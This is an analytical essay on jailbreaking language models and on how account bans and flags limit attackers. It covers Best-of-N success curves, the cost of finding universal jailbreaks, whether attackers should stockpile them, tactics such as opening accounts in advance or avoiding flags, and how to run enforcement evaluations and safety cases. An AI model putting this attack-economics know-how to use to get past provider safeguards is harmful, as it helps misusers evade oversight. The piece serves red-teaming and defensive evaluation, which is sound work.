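*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack and tested it on 159 harmful requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, 41% at 100 tries would imply a success probability per try, p, of about 0.5%, and the attack would have succeeded on practically every request well before 10,000 tries.

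They found that success roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate after N tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The requests that were hard for one model also tended to be hard for others, so an attacker stuck on a request may not get much further by changing providers.

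Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law by giving each request its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and a parameter called α controls how many requests are nearly impossible. After measuring success at n tries, they predict it at a larger number N:

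ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The formula predicts that it will break 84% within 1,000 tries. If every request were equally hard, the figure would be over 99.9%. In tests of the formula, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method that applied the free-tries formula to each request's observed success rate.

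When some requests are harder than others, one account's average chance of success barely changes, but an attacker who needs one particular answer may need far more accounts on average. Suppose half of the requests have a p of 2% and the other half 0.01%. The average chance of success before the ban is 9.1%, close to the 9.5% in the original example. But an easy request takes 5.5 accounts on average and a hard one about 1,000, so the overall average is about 500 instead of 10.5. An attacker who would accept any of several answers can skip the hard requests.

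Feng, Liu and colleagues found that α was often below 1. At such values, their model implies an infinite average number of tries, because a few requests are almost impossible to break. An evaluator should therefore report the share of requests broken within a given number of accounts, or the median number of accounts per request, instead of the average.

Biroli disputes the power law. In tests on small open-weight models, success at large N grew faster than a fixed power law would predict, and the hardest requests determined the result. Biroli's alternative assumes difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so extremely hard requests are rarer than in the beta model. When it was fitted on 100 tries and extended to 10,000, its estimate of the share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 on two models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta model.

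Under Biroli's model, the average number of tries is finite but still misleading. For one of the language models tested, the fitted values imply that a typical request takes about 81 tries, while the average is about 380. Most of these tests added random noise to the language model's internal numbers, which a customer of a hosted service can't do, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the counts.

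The same pattern appears in a newer commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In one setting without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

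Tries also count only if they differ. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that a hundred tries in one of their tests had been almost exact repeats, because neither the prompt nor the model's settings introduced any variation. They reran the tests and recommend checking how many distinct responses each request produces. They also found that the share of tries a defence stops poorly predicts how well it withstands a persistent attacker. One defence stopped 99.8% of tries and another 95.6%, but within 100 tries the first failed on 12 of 100 requests and the second on 10.

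### Accounts that share progress or fall together

Treating every account as a fresh start underestimates an attacker who learns, because the attacker keeps their notes and best prompts after a ban. If p started at 1% and doubled after each lost account, the attacker in the original example would need about 3.4 accounts instead of 10.5.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) includes a model in which progress lasts until the defender discovers the attacker and repairs the defences. With a single defence, it puts an attacker's chance of getting through undetected at

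(1 − d)^((1 − p)/p),

where (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before a success. At p = 1% and d = 5%, this gives 0.6%. The exact answer is s, or 17%, because many of the successes come from lucky attackers who fail far fewer times than average. The error becomes serious when there are many attackers. With 20 of them, the formula gives a 12% chance that at least one gets through, but the true figure is 97%.

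Linked accounts have the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker has ten accounts, with d at 50% and m at 5. If the provider closes them independently, the attacker has a 63% chance of success before losing them all. If each ban has a 20% chance of exposing the whole set, the chance of success falls to 33%. If the first ban always closes all ten, it falls to 9.5%, the same as with one account.

### Ready-made jailbreaks

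The attempt budget hardly matters to someone who starts with a working jailbreak. At p = 75% and d = 50%, the attacker has an 86% chance of succeeding before the first flag, so even a ban on the first flag would usually come too late.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. In July 2026, they combined known techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks and tested them on four leading models. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way, if any exist, would cost more than $14,000.

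Copying an exact prompt from a website may not work, because providers patch widely shared ones. Timm and colleagues found that the underlying techniques still work once someone adapts them. Suppose an adapted prompt works on 20% of attempts, and the provider flags half of the failures and bans the account at the fifth flag. An attacker would then have an 87% chance of succeeding before the account is banned.

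Even a partly effective prompt can greatly reduce the number of accounts an attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a prepared opening that worked on only 6.3% of requests by itself on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Best-of-N needed up to 6,000 tries per request to break 74% of requests without the opening, and up to 274 with it. At ten tries per account, the hardest of those requests would use up about 600 accounts without the opening and 27 with it.

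### Finding a jailbreak and using it

Bans are a much greater obstacle to finding a jailbreak than to using one. In the Grok test, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, and the first round sent 40 harmful requests per combination. An attacker copying that round would send about 635 requests for each universal jailbreak found. If the provider flagged half of those requests and closed accounts at the fifth flag, the search would use about 63 accounts. These would cost $63 at a dollar each or about $3,800 at $60 each, compared with the $58 estimate. A careful attacker could reduce this cost by dropping weak combinations after one or two requests.

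Finding a jailbreak can also take a lot of skilled work. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months of releases, though testers still broke every system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Someone who receives the finished jailbreak can skip that work.

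Successful uses can bring flags too. Let g be the chance that the provider flags a successful use. The average number of successes before the m-th flag is

m × p / ((1 − p)d + p × g).

At p = 75%, d = 50% and m = 5, an account yields 30 answers if the provider never flags successes, about 19 if it flags 10% of them, and 7.5 if it flags half. This assumes that flags arrive immediately. If flags take a week, the attacker may have everything they need before the account closes.

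Best-of-N doesn't save attempts in the same way, because each prompt it finds is a garbled version of one request. Hughes and colleagues found that even resending a successful text prompt worked only about 30% of the time. At p = 1% and d = 50%, each new request sets off about 50 flags on average, so getting answers to ten requests would use up about 99 accounts, whereas a universal jailbreak could usually get all ten answers from one account.

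If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can skip the search too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates this using two curves for an attacker's chance of success over time, one with safeguards and one without. Attackers follow the curve with safeguards until the jailbreak is released, then keep their progress and continue along the curve without safeguards. For example, an attacker who spent ten weeks on work that would take two without safeguards would continue as if starting week three without them. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak then no longer protects the provider, which has to rely on enforcement to catch people using it.

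### Saving a jailbreak for later

An attacker who uses a good jailbreak risks losing the jailbreak as well as the account, since the provider may study the flagged conversation and patch the weakness. If the jailbreak would be worth $10,000 in future use and each use has a 1% chance of getting it patched, the expected loss from patching is $100 per use, more than the loss of a $60 account.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, argues that attackers may therefore save their best jailbreaks for more capable models. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models the choice with two quantities. The first is the jailbreak's half-life h, the time in which its chance of still working falls by half. The second is τ, the time in which model capabilities double. Using the jailbreak now is worth 1 unit, and each doubling of capabilities adds another unit.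 The expected value of waiting Δ months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

The post sets τ to 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research group METR of the length of tasks AI can complete. At that value, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
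|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

The last row uses five years, the estimate the post cites for how long secret software flaws typically survive. With that figure, an attacker would wait almost seven years, which is hard to believe when the leading models change every few months.

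The model also leaves out the option of using the jailbreak both now and later. Let b be the chance that using it now gets it patched. Using it now and again at the best later date is worth 1 + (1 − b) × U(Δ*), while using it only at that later date is worth U(Δ*). Waiting is therefore better only if b is greater than 1/U(Δ*), which is 53% with a 12-month half-life and 82% with a six-month half-life. An attacker who can use a jailbreak quietly has little reason to save it, though they may still limit how often they use it.

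It is also doubtful that jailbreaks have a steady half-life. 0DIN, which tests AI models for security weaknesses, found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. If the catalogue stayed the same, about 70% survived the first change of model and 12% the second. At 12%, waiting would be worthwhile only if the new model were about eight times as valuable to the attacker. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because testing ended early, and a secret jailbreak may last longer than one in a catalogue.

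The result also depends on how value grows. If value doubled with each doubling of capabilities instead of rising by one unit, an attacker should act immediately when h is shorter than τ and wait forever when h is longer. The post acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than it assumes. Impatience also shortens the best delay. For a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life, the delay falls from 13 months to about six weeks if the attacker values a result half as much for every six months it is late.

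The post's author thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. If they are, a provider's logs would understate what attackers can do, because the best jailbreaks would not have triggered any flags yet.

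## Running and reporting an evaluation with enforcement switched on

To calculate an attempt budget, an evaluator needs to know what share of failures the provider flags and how many flags lead to a ban. The major providers publish neither figure, but an evaluator can estimate both by having testers attack the service with enforcement switched on. A second group should use accounts exempt from enforcement, so the evaluator can separate the effect of bans from the strength of the other safeguards.

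In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported automated attacks that took about 660,000 queries ($330) against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000 ($210) against OpenAI's. The attacks used accounts that were exempt from bans, and the researchers expect that repeated flags would probably get ordinary accounts banned.

Because each query costs so little, accounts would be the attacker's main expense. If the provider flagged only 1% of the 660,000 queries and closed each account at its fifth flag, the attack would use up 1,320 accounts, which would cost $1,320 at $1 each or $79,200 at $60 each. A test on exempt accounts can't show whether an attacker would pay that much or find a method that triggers fewer flags. But if the testers had used only ordinary accounts, a few early bans might have ended the test before they found a weakness that someone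 with a finished jailbreak could exploit.

### Agreeing terms with the provider

Opening a new account after a ban may break the provider's rules, so the evaluator needs written permission before starting. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists precautions that other industries take when outsiders examine sensitive systems, including an engagement letter, rules of engagement, a liaison at the company, audit trails, and temporary accounts that shut off automatically. When one of these accounts shuts off, the evaluator should log it as expired so that nobody mistakes it for a ban.

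A test of enforcement also needs agreement on:

- which measures the exempt accounts escape, since an account that can't be banned may still be slowed down
- whether the provider will share its records of flags, account reviews and linked accounts
- whether the provider will update its safeguards during the test
- whom the provider will contact before reporting a tester to the police
- what happens to testers' personal accounts if the provider links them to the test
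- what the evaluator may publish

The staff who decide on bans should not know which ordinary accounts belong to testers. Bounty programmes often make testers identifiable. In its security bounty on HackerOne, a bounty platform, Anthropic tells participants to register with a HackerOne email address and add an identifying header. This helps Anthropic investigate their reports, but would also make the accounts easy to recognise in an enforcement test. The liaison could withhold the list of test accounts from the enforcement team until the test ends.

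### Fixing the attacker's resources

The evaluator decides in advance how much money, time, skill and access the simulated attacker has. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* considers a novice with less than $30,000. It gives testers at least the resources the novice would have, including other AI models, hired online workers and jailbreaks from black markets. If accounts cost $60 each, $30,000 would buy 500. A test that stops after five accounts can estimate how quickly this attacker would lose accounts, but not whether they would eventually succeed.

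Testers can't legally buy stolen keys or borrowed identities. The safety-case paper suggests using expert judgement to allow for illegal methods. An evaluator could also prepare a pool of replacement accounts, charge testers a fixed price for each, and impose a fixed wait before they receive it. However, if one organisation opens the whole pool with the same payment card, the provider may find the accounts easier to link than a real attacker's.

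### Running the two arms

The evaluator assigns testers at random to exempt or ordinary accounts and gives both groups the same harmful requests, model version and dates. Each tester should work in only one group, because someone who found a jailbreak on an exempt account could otherwise reuse it on an ordinary account and succeed on the first try.

The test has to last longer than the provider takes to act. Under OpenAI's general checks, an organisation usually has seven days between a warning and loss of access. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK institute, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test that short might record no bans even if the provider would have closed every account on the eighth day.

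Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits can also prevent outside testers from collecting enough data for statistically significant results. Raising the limits in both arms would solve this but remove one of the defences under test, so it is better to add testers or extend the test.

Two kinds of control account are useful. The first kind sends undisguised prohibited requests to check that enforcement is on. If the provider never acts against these accounts, a lack of bans on other accounts is poor evidence that testers avoided detection. The second kind sends harmless questions about the same subjects to measure how often the provider bans honest users.

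Updates to the safeguards complicate the comparison. If the provider patches a jailbreak discovered on an exempt account, testers on ordinary accounts face a stronger system even though they revealed nothing themselves. The provider can freeze the safeguards for both arms, or keep patching them as it would in normal service and record the dates. Freezing them makes the effect of bans easier to measure but leaves out patching, a defence that real attackers would face.

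### Letting testers adapt

Testers will protect their accounts only if they have a reason to. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. That reward encourages people to find a jailbreak but not to avoid being flagged while searching. In the safety-case paper, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for evading the safeguards, including any monitoring that would get an account banned. The paper also recommends against hiring testers who own shares in the developer, because they would gain if a half-hearted attack helped the model pass.

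Testers should know whatever a real attacker could learn about the rules. They should be free to wait between attempts, practise on another model, split their work between accounts, or abandon an account before the provider bans it. A practice round helps them learn how enforcement works, but the totals should include its queries and lost accounts.

Testers may also get better feedback than an attacker would. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic acknowledges that a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. The safety-case paper limits testers to one grader submission every five minutes, mainly to stop them from gaming the grader.

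### Logging the test

The testers' software records the time, account, model version, prompt, response and error code for every query, as well as each slowdown, warning and ban. The provider then adds the flags that testers couldn't see, including any from later reviews. Completing the record sheet before and after the test will reveal any changes to the published rules.

### The measures

A run is one tester's attempt at a set of harmful requests, using however many accounts the test allows. A success is one request for which the tester gets the forbidden answer.

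- Success before the first ban is the share of runs on ordinary accounts with at least one success before the provider closes an account.
- Accounts lost per success is the number of banned accounts in all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes.
- Total queries and flagged queries are separate counts for the whole test, including practice.
- Time to detection is the time from the first jailbreak attempt until the provider marks the account as suspicious. An outside evaluator without the provider's records has to use the first visible warning, slowdown or ban.
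- Harmful help obtained before action is the number of successes before the first ban. If answers vary in quality, the evaluator can score each from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards) and add up the scores.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each arm has 40 testers, and each tester has ten harmful requests, 30 days and up to 1,000 queries. Testers in the ordinary arm can use up to five accounts.

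| Invented results | Exempt accounts | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 240 of 400 (60%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Runs with a success before the first ban | Not applicable | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Accounts lost | 0 | 120 |
| Accounts lost per success | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total queries | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| Flagged queries | 9,600 (40%) | 1,800 (15%) |
| Median time to detection | 3 hours | 14 hours |
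| Median time to first ban | Not applicable | 2 days |
| Successes before the first ban | Not applicable | 28 (0.7 per run) |

Testers with ordinary accounts got a third as many answers as the exempt testers. They used more queries per success (150 versus 100) but drew fewer flags (22.5 versus 40), which suggests that they were trying to protect their accounts.

Suppose ten of the runs lost all five accounts. Part of the fall in success rate from 60% to 20% would then come from the evaluator's five-account cap, because a real attacker could keep buying accounts. At $60 per account and an average of 1.5 accounts per success, each success would cost $90. The evaluator should report that cost next to the success rate, along with the number of runs that reached the cap.

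A delay between detection and a ban can also let more jailbreaks succeed. If 11 of the 28 early successes came after the provider had marked the account, an immediate ban would have prevented those 11. It would also have left no time for human review, so the evaluator needs the results from the honest accounts to judge whether faster bans would be worthwhile.

If the provider has not banned four of the testers by the end of a 30-day evaluation, the evaluator should count their time to first ban as "more than 30 days" when calculating the median. Leaving them out would make enforcement look faster than it was.

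With only 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share that succeed before the first ban is wide, at about 22% to 50%. An evaluator should calculate this interval by counting each run, rather than each request, as one observation, because one tester's ten requests share accounts and jailbreaks and so are not independent.

### Whether Anthropic's 2025 challenge applied bans

Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 is one of the largest published tests of a jailbreak defence. It involved 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

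Neither Anthropic's account nor HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* mentions bans. But Anthropic describes ways the challenge was easier for attackers than normal service. For example, it says that in normal service it could look for and investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that participants faced little or no enforcement. The average of nearly 900 chats per participant is consistent with that, since many of those chats would have been blocked attempts.

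The 3,700 hours therefore measure how long the classifiers lasted against people who could probably keep trying. They can't show how many accounts an attacker would have lost.

The 339 participants were only those who had passed at least one level. The challenge drew 13,960 people, who held more than 800,000 chats. Four complete passes come to about 13 per million chats if only the 339 participants' chats are counted, and about 5 per million if everyone's are. Anthropic had a good reason to concentrate on experienced jailbreakers, but an evaluator should decide whose queries will count before seeing who succeeded.

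### Simulated bans

Real bans interrupt testers and make results more volatile, so the safety-case paper evaluates bans separately. In its main evaluation, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds a penalty to their time spent. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts.

If getting a new account takes 48 hours on average, a tester who works for 20 hours and triggers three simulated bans has a recorded total of 164 hours (20 + 3 × 48). The tester still has a reason to avoid flags, and the evaluator collects more attempts from each person.

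A simulated ban is realistic only to the extent that its rule matches the provider's actual enforcement. Evaluators can't learn from it that a live review team is slow, or that the provider recognises a returning attacker by their payment card. An evaluator who uses simulated bans for most of the test should also run some ordinary accounts to check these things.

### Replaying logs against a ban rule

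The easiest substitute needs no new testing. The evaluator takes the logs from exempt accounts, chooses a rule such as "ban at the third flag", and works out at what point the rule would have closed each account. The evaluator can compare dozens of rules this way in an afternoon.

Suppose a tester on an exempt account drew flags on queries 2, 3, 5 and 8 and got the forbidden answer on query 7. Under the three-flag rule, the account would have closed at query 5, so the replay records no success before the first ban. But the tester did not risk a ban by sending query 5. If they had, they might have tried the prompt on another model first or waited for old flags to expire.

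In the invented results, the provider recorded 15 flags for every ban on ordinary accounts (1,800 ÷ 120). Under a 15-flag rule, the exempt testers would have lost 640 accounts (9,600 ÷ 15), or 2.7 per success. The testers who actually faced bans lost 1.5 per success. The replay used the right number of flags per ban, but its estimate of accounts lost per success was nearly twice as high because the exempt testers had been careless.

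Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned their attack on a commercial image filter to avoid flags, which more than halved the number of accounts it would use up. Replaying the original attack's log could not have shown this reduction.

Replay is more reliable for automated attacks that would send the same queries whether or not an account was banned, such as a simple Best-of-N script. It is also useful for rejecting weak rules, because if careless testers would mostly have succeeded before a ban, careful ones probably would too. When a replay suggests that a rule works well, the evaluator still needs to test the rule on people who know about it.

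### Common errors

Many mistakes leave signs in the logs or results.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The provider recognised and spared the testers' ordinary accounts | Many flags but no warnings or bans, even on the openly prohibited control account |
| The test ended too soon | Few bans during the test, then many in the following week |
| Testers had no reason to protect their accounts | Similar shares of flagged queries in both arms |
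| A jailbreak spread from the exempt arm | Sudden first-try successes on ordinary accounts, with the same wording |
| The provider updated its safeguards midway | Success rates fall on the same date in both arms |
| The script counted rate-limit errors as refusals | "Refusals" with error code 429, mostly during bursts of traffic |
| The provider linked the testers' accounts | Several accounts close together, including some with no flags |
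| The evaluator left out accounts lost in failed runs | Accounts lost per success is lower than total bans divided by total successes |
| Nobody tested honest accounts | Stricter ban rules always look better |

A provider may link a real attacker's accounts too, so linked accounts are not necessarily a fault in the test. The test is flawed if the provider links them through something only testers share, such as an office network. In that case, the evaluator should report any resulting bans separately and, if possible, repeat the affected runs with separate connections.

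### When bans shut out independent researchers

A researcher without an agreement with the provider may lose an account they need for other work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist repeatedly lost access while showing that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to return.

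The paper proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Trusted universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their API keys, or an independently reviewed appeals process could restore suspended accounts.

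Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies would find it hard to distinguish researchers from attackers. They argue that the legal protection would not help criminals because it would depend on conduct, which a court could examine later. That answer is reasonable for lawsuits but less convincing for account bans, because a provider that waits to learn someone's intentions may give them a harmful answer in the meantime. Approval in advance avoids this problem but excludes researchers whom no approved institution will support.

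The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* reports that OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The AI company Cohere allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promises. The other companies' protections covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account.

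HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The announcement doesn't mention account suspensions. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that each programme chooses whether to adopt it, that doing so doesn't change which systems the programme covers, and that a company shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith.

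Reporting a jailbreak is still difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one. Both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which is open to anyone and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Participants can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

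Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates fixes for software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the tool depends on companies choosing to respond.

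None of these reporting routes is guaranteed to permit a two-arm test. A non-disclosure agreement could stop the evaluator from publishing how many accounts testers lost. Programmes for vetted users don't solve the problem either, because their members may face looser safeguards than ordinary customers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that safe harbours should protect legitimate assessments from account suspension and loss of access, as well as from legal action. Developers could promise this by contract, without a new law. In an enforcement test, though, protecting every account from suspension would make the ordinary arm exempt too. The contract should let the developer ban the test accounts as usual, but require it to leave the researchers' other accounts alone and restore any it closes by mistake.

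## Deciding how far a safety argument can rely on bans

In the invented test results, enforcement cut the share of harmful requests answered from 60% to 20%. A provider with real results like these might cite them in a safety case to justify releasing a more capable model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in the setting where people will use it. Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers have recently adapted them.

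*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* sets out a safety argument for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm. To support this claim, the developer must show that its tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work, that it can respond within a month when risk starts to rise, and that the safeguards will stay in place. It must also show that it hasn't overestimated how long bans delay an attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this argument as one possible way to use test results in deciding whether to release an assistant.

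### From testers' hours to deterred attackers

Paid testers first try to get a set of harmful requests answered. The developer then plots how many answers each tester has obtained over time, including time penalties for simulated bans.

The developer then puts the results into an uplift model. This measures uplift against conventional tools, as Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend, instead of against a weak AI model. The model calculates expected annual harm as

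R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The paper's formula for the second case contains the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

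Safeguards reduce R by delaying attackers. Suppose an attacker sends Q requests a week, so r requests take r/Q weeks on an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) weeks, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

With bans, the attacker makes the same progress but more slowly, and some attackers give up before they succeed. Bans enter the model only through E(r), the time spent on jailbreaking plus the number of bans multiplied by the time needed to regain access.

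The paper gives no figure for the time needed to regain access, so this example uses invented numbers. A harmful project needs 60 answers and would take six weeks with an unprotected assistant, or 26 weeks without AI. Only people who finish can cause the harm, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. Each year, 100 people keep trying for at least two weeks, the paper's minimum for an attempt, and half of those remaining give up every four weeks. Jailbreaking adds four weeks to the project, and replacing 14 lost accounts at two days each adds another four.

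| Situation | Weeks needed | People who last that long | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 26 | 1.6 | 0.16 | Not applicable |
| Unprotected assistant | 6 | 50 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Safeguards, no credit for bans | 10 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Safeguards and bans, accounts replaced one at a time | 14 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Safeguards and bans, accounts all opened in advance | 10.3 | 24 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

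If the developer's limit were 1.5 extra successes a year, the assistant would pass only because of the bans. It would fail if attackers opened their accounts in advance, even if the provider banned accounts just as often.

The model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so it treats two days of waiting like two days of work. This probably overstates the effect of bans, since an attacker can do something else while waiting. The model also leaves out the price of accounts and the fear of prosecution, which understates the effect of bans. The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

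### Monitoring after release

Testers continue to attack the assistant after release, and the developer keeps updating its estimate of the risk. The paper's numerical example simulates the release of a universal jailbreak. At the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit. The developer allows itself one month to respond, which leaves a margin of two months. A developer that took ten weeks to notice the jailbreak would have no margin left.

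The simulation includes no benefit from bans after the jailbreak becomes public. This is a cautious choice, since the provider may still catch people using the jailbreak.

The one-month response is only a promise, and outsiders have reason to be wary of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to outside testers but set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act on a finding.

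### The case for counting bans

Real attackers who use the service face bans. A provider whose safety argument ignored bans might withhold a useful model, or block many more harmless requests to compensate.

Bans also penalise attackers for failed attempts, and providers can use them against attacks that no single-request filter stops, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking and split tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that the model's defences include looking back over patterns of misuse. If some jailbreaks will always work, the provider needs a way to stop the people who use them.

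Account records can also show whether serious attackers are present. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes a separate biology service and discusses a rule for when to tighten or close it. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the provider's models, the provider would shut down the service or pay for enough extra human review to make failure five times less likely. A provider that kept no records of its users could not follow such a rule.

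### The case against

Outsiders can't check most claims about bans. The major providers don't publish how many flags close an account, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that company safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The company making the argument also usually wants to release the model, and *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the concern that setting out to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. But it also quotes Joshua Clymer, the safety-case paper's first author, who expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking.

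The rules also change. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to both models from their launch in June. By late November, the company was publicly testing its alternative for customers who hold their own data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rulebook.

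Those changes were public, but a provider could raise the number of flags that triggers a ban from 5 to 50 without announcing it. In the earlier attempt-budget example, that would reduce the number of accounts an attacker needs from 10.5 to 1.6.

The safety case has its weakest evidence about well-funded attackers, who can buy accounts, because it relies on expert judgement to assess illegal methods that testers can't use.

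A ban may also come too late. IT Brew (2025) quotes OpenAI's account of banning a user, possibly in China, who had been asking ChatGPT to help with promotional materials and project plans. The user may already have received that help before the ban.

### Short answers and long projects

The strength of these objections depends on how many answers the harm requires and who is asking. In tests of whether models would help with fraud, UK AISI distinguished non-technical individuals, skilled individuals and organised groups. The table below compares a casual user with one account to an organised group with 500.

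Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a 1.4% chance that one attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse. Suppose that attempts are independent and equally hard, and that the provider flags half of all failed attempts, closes an account at its fifth flag and never links accounts.

| Attacker | Chance of getting one short answer | Chance of getting 60 answers |
|---|---|---|
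| Casual user, one account | 13% | Almost zero |
| Organised group, 500 accounts | Almost 100% | About 90% |

The bans help a great deal against one casual user, who would almost certainly get the short answer eventually if failures carried no penalty. But if 20 such people tried, the chance that at least one would succeed is 94%. That might be tolerable if the answer helped with a minor fraud, but not if it could lead to mass deaths.

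Getting all 60 answers would use up about 420 accounts. At $60 each, they would cost about $25,000, which is within the safety-case paper's $30,000 budget for a novice. But replacing them one at a time, at two days each, would take more than two years, so the wait would probably deter a lone novice more than the price. An organised group could prepare the accounts in advance.

A long project uses up fewer accounts once the attacker has a finished jailbreak. If the jailbreak yields 30 answers per account, as in the earlier example, getting 60 answers would use up about two accounts.

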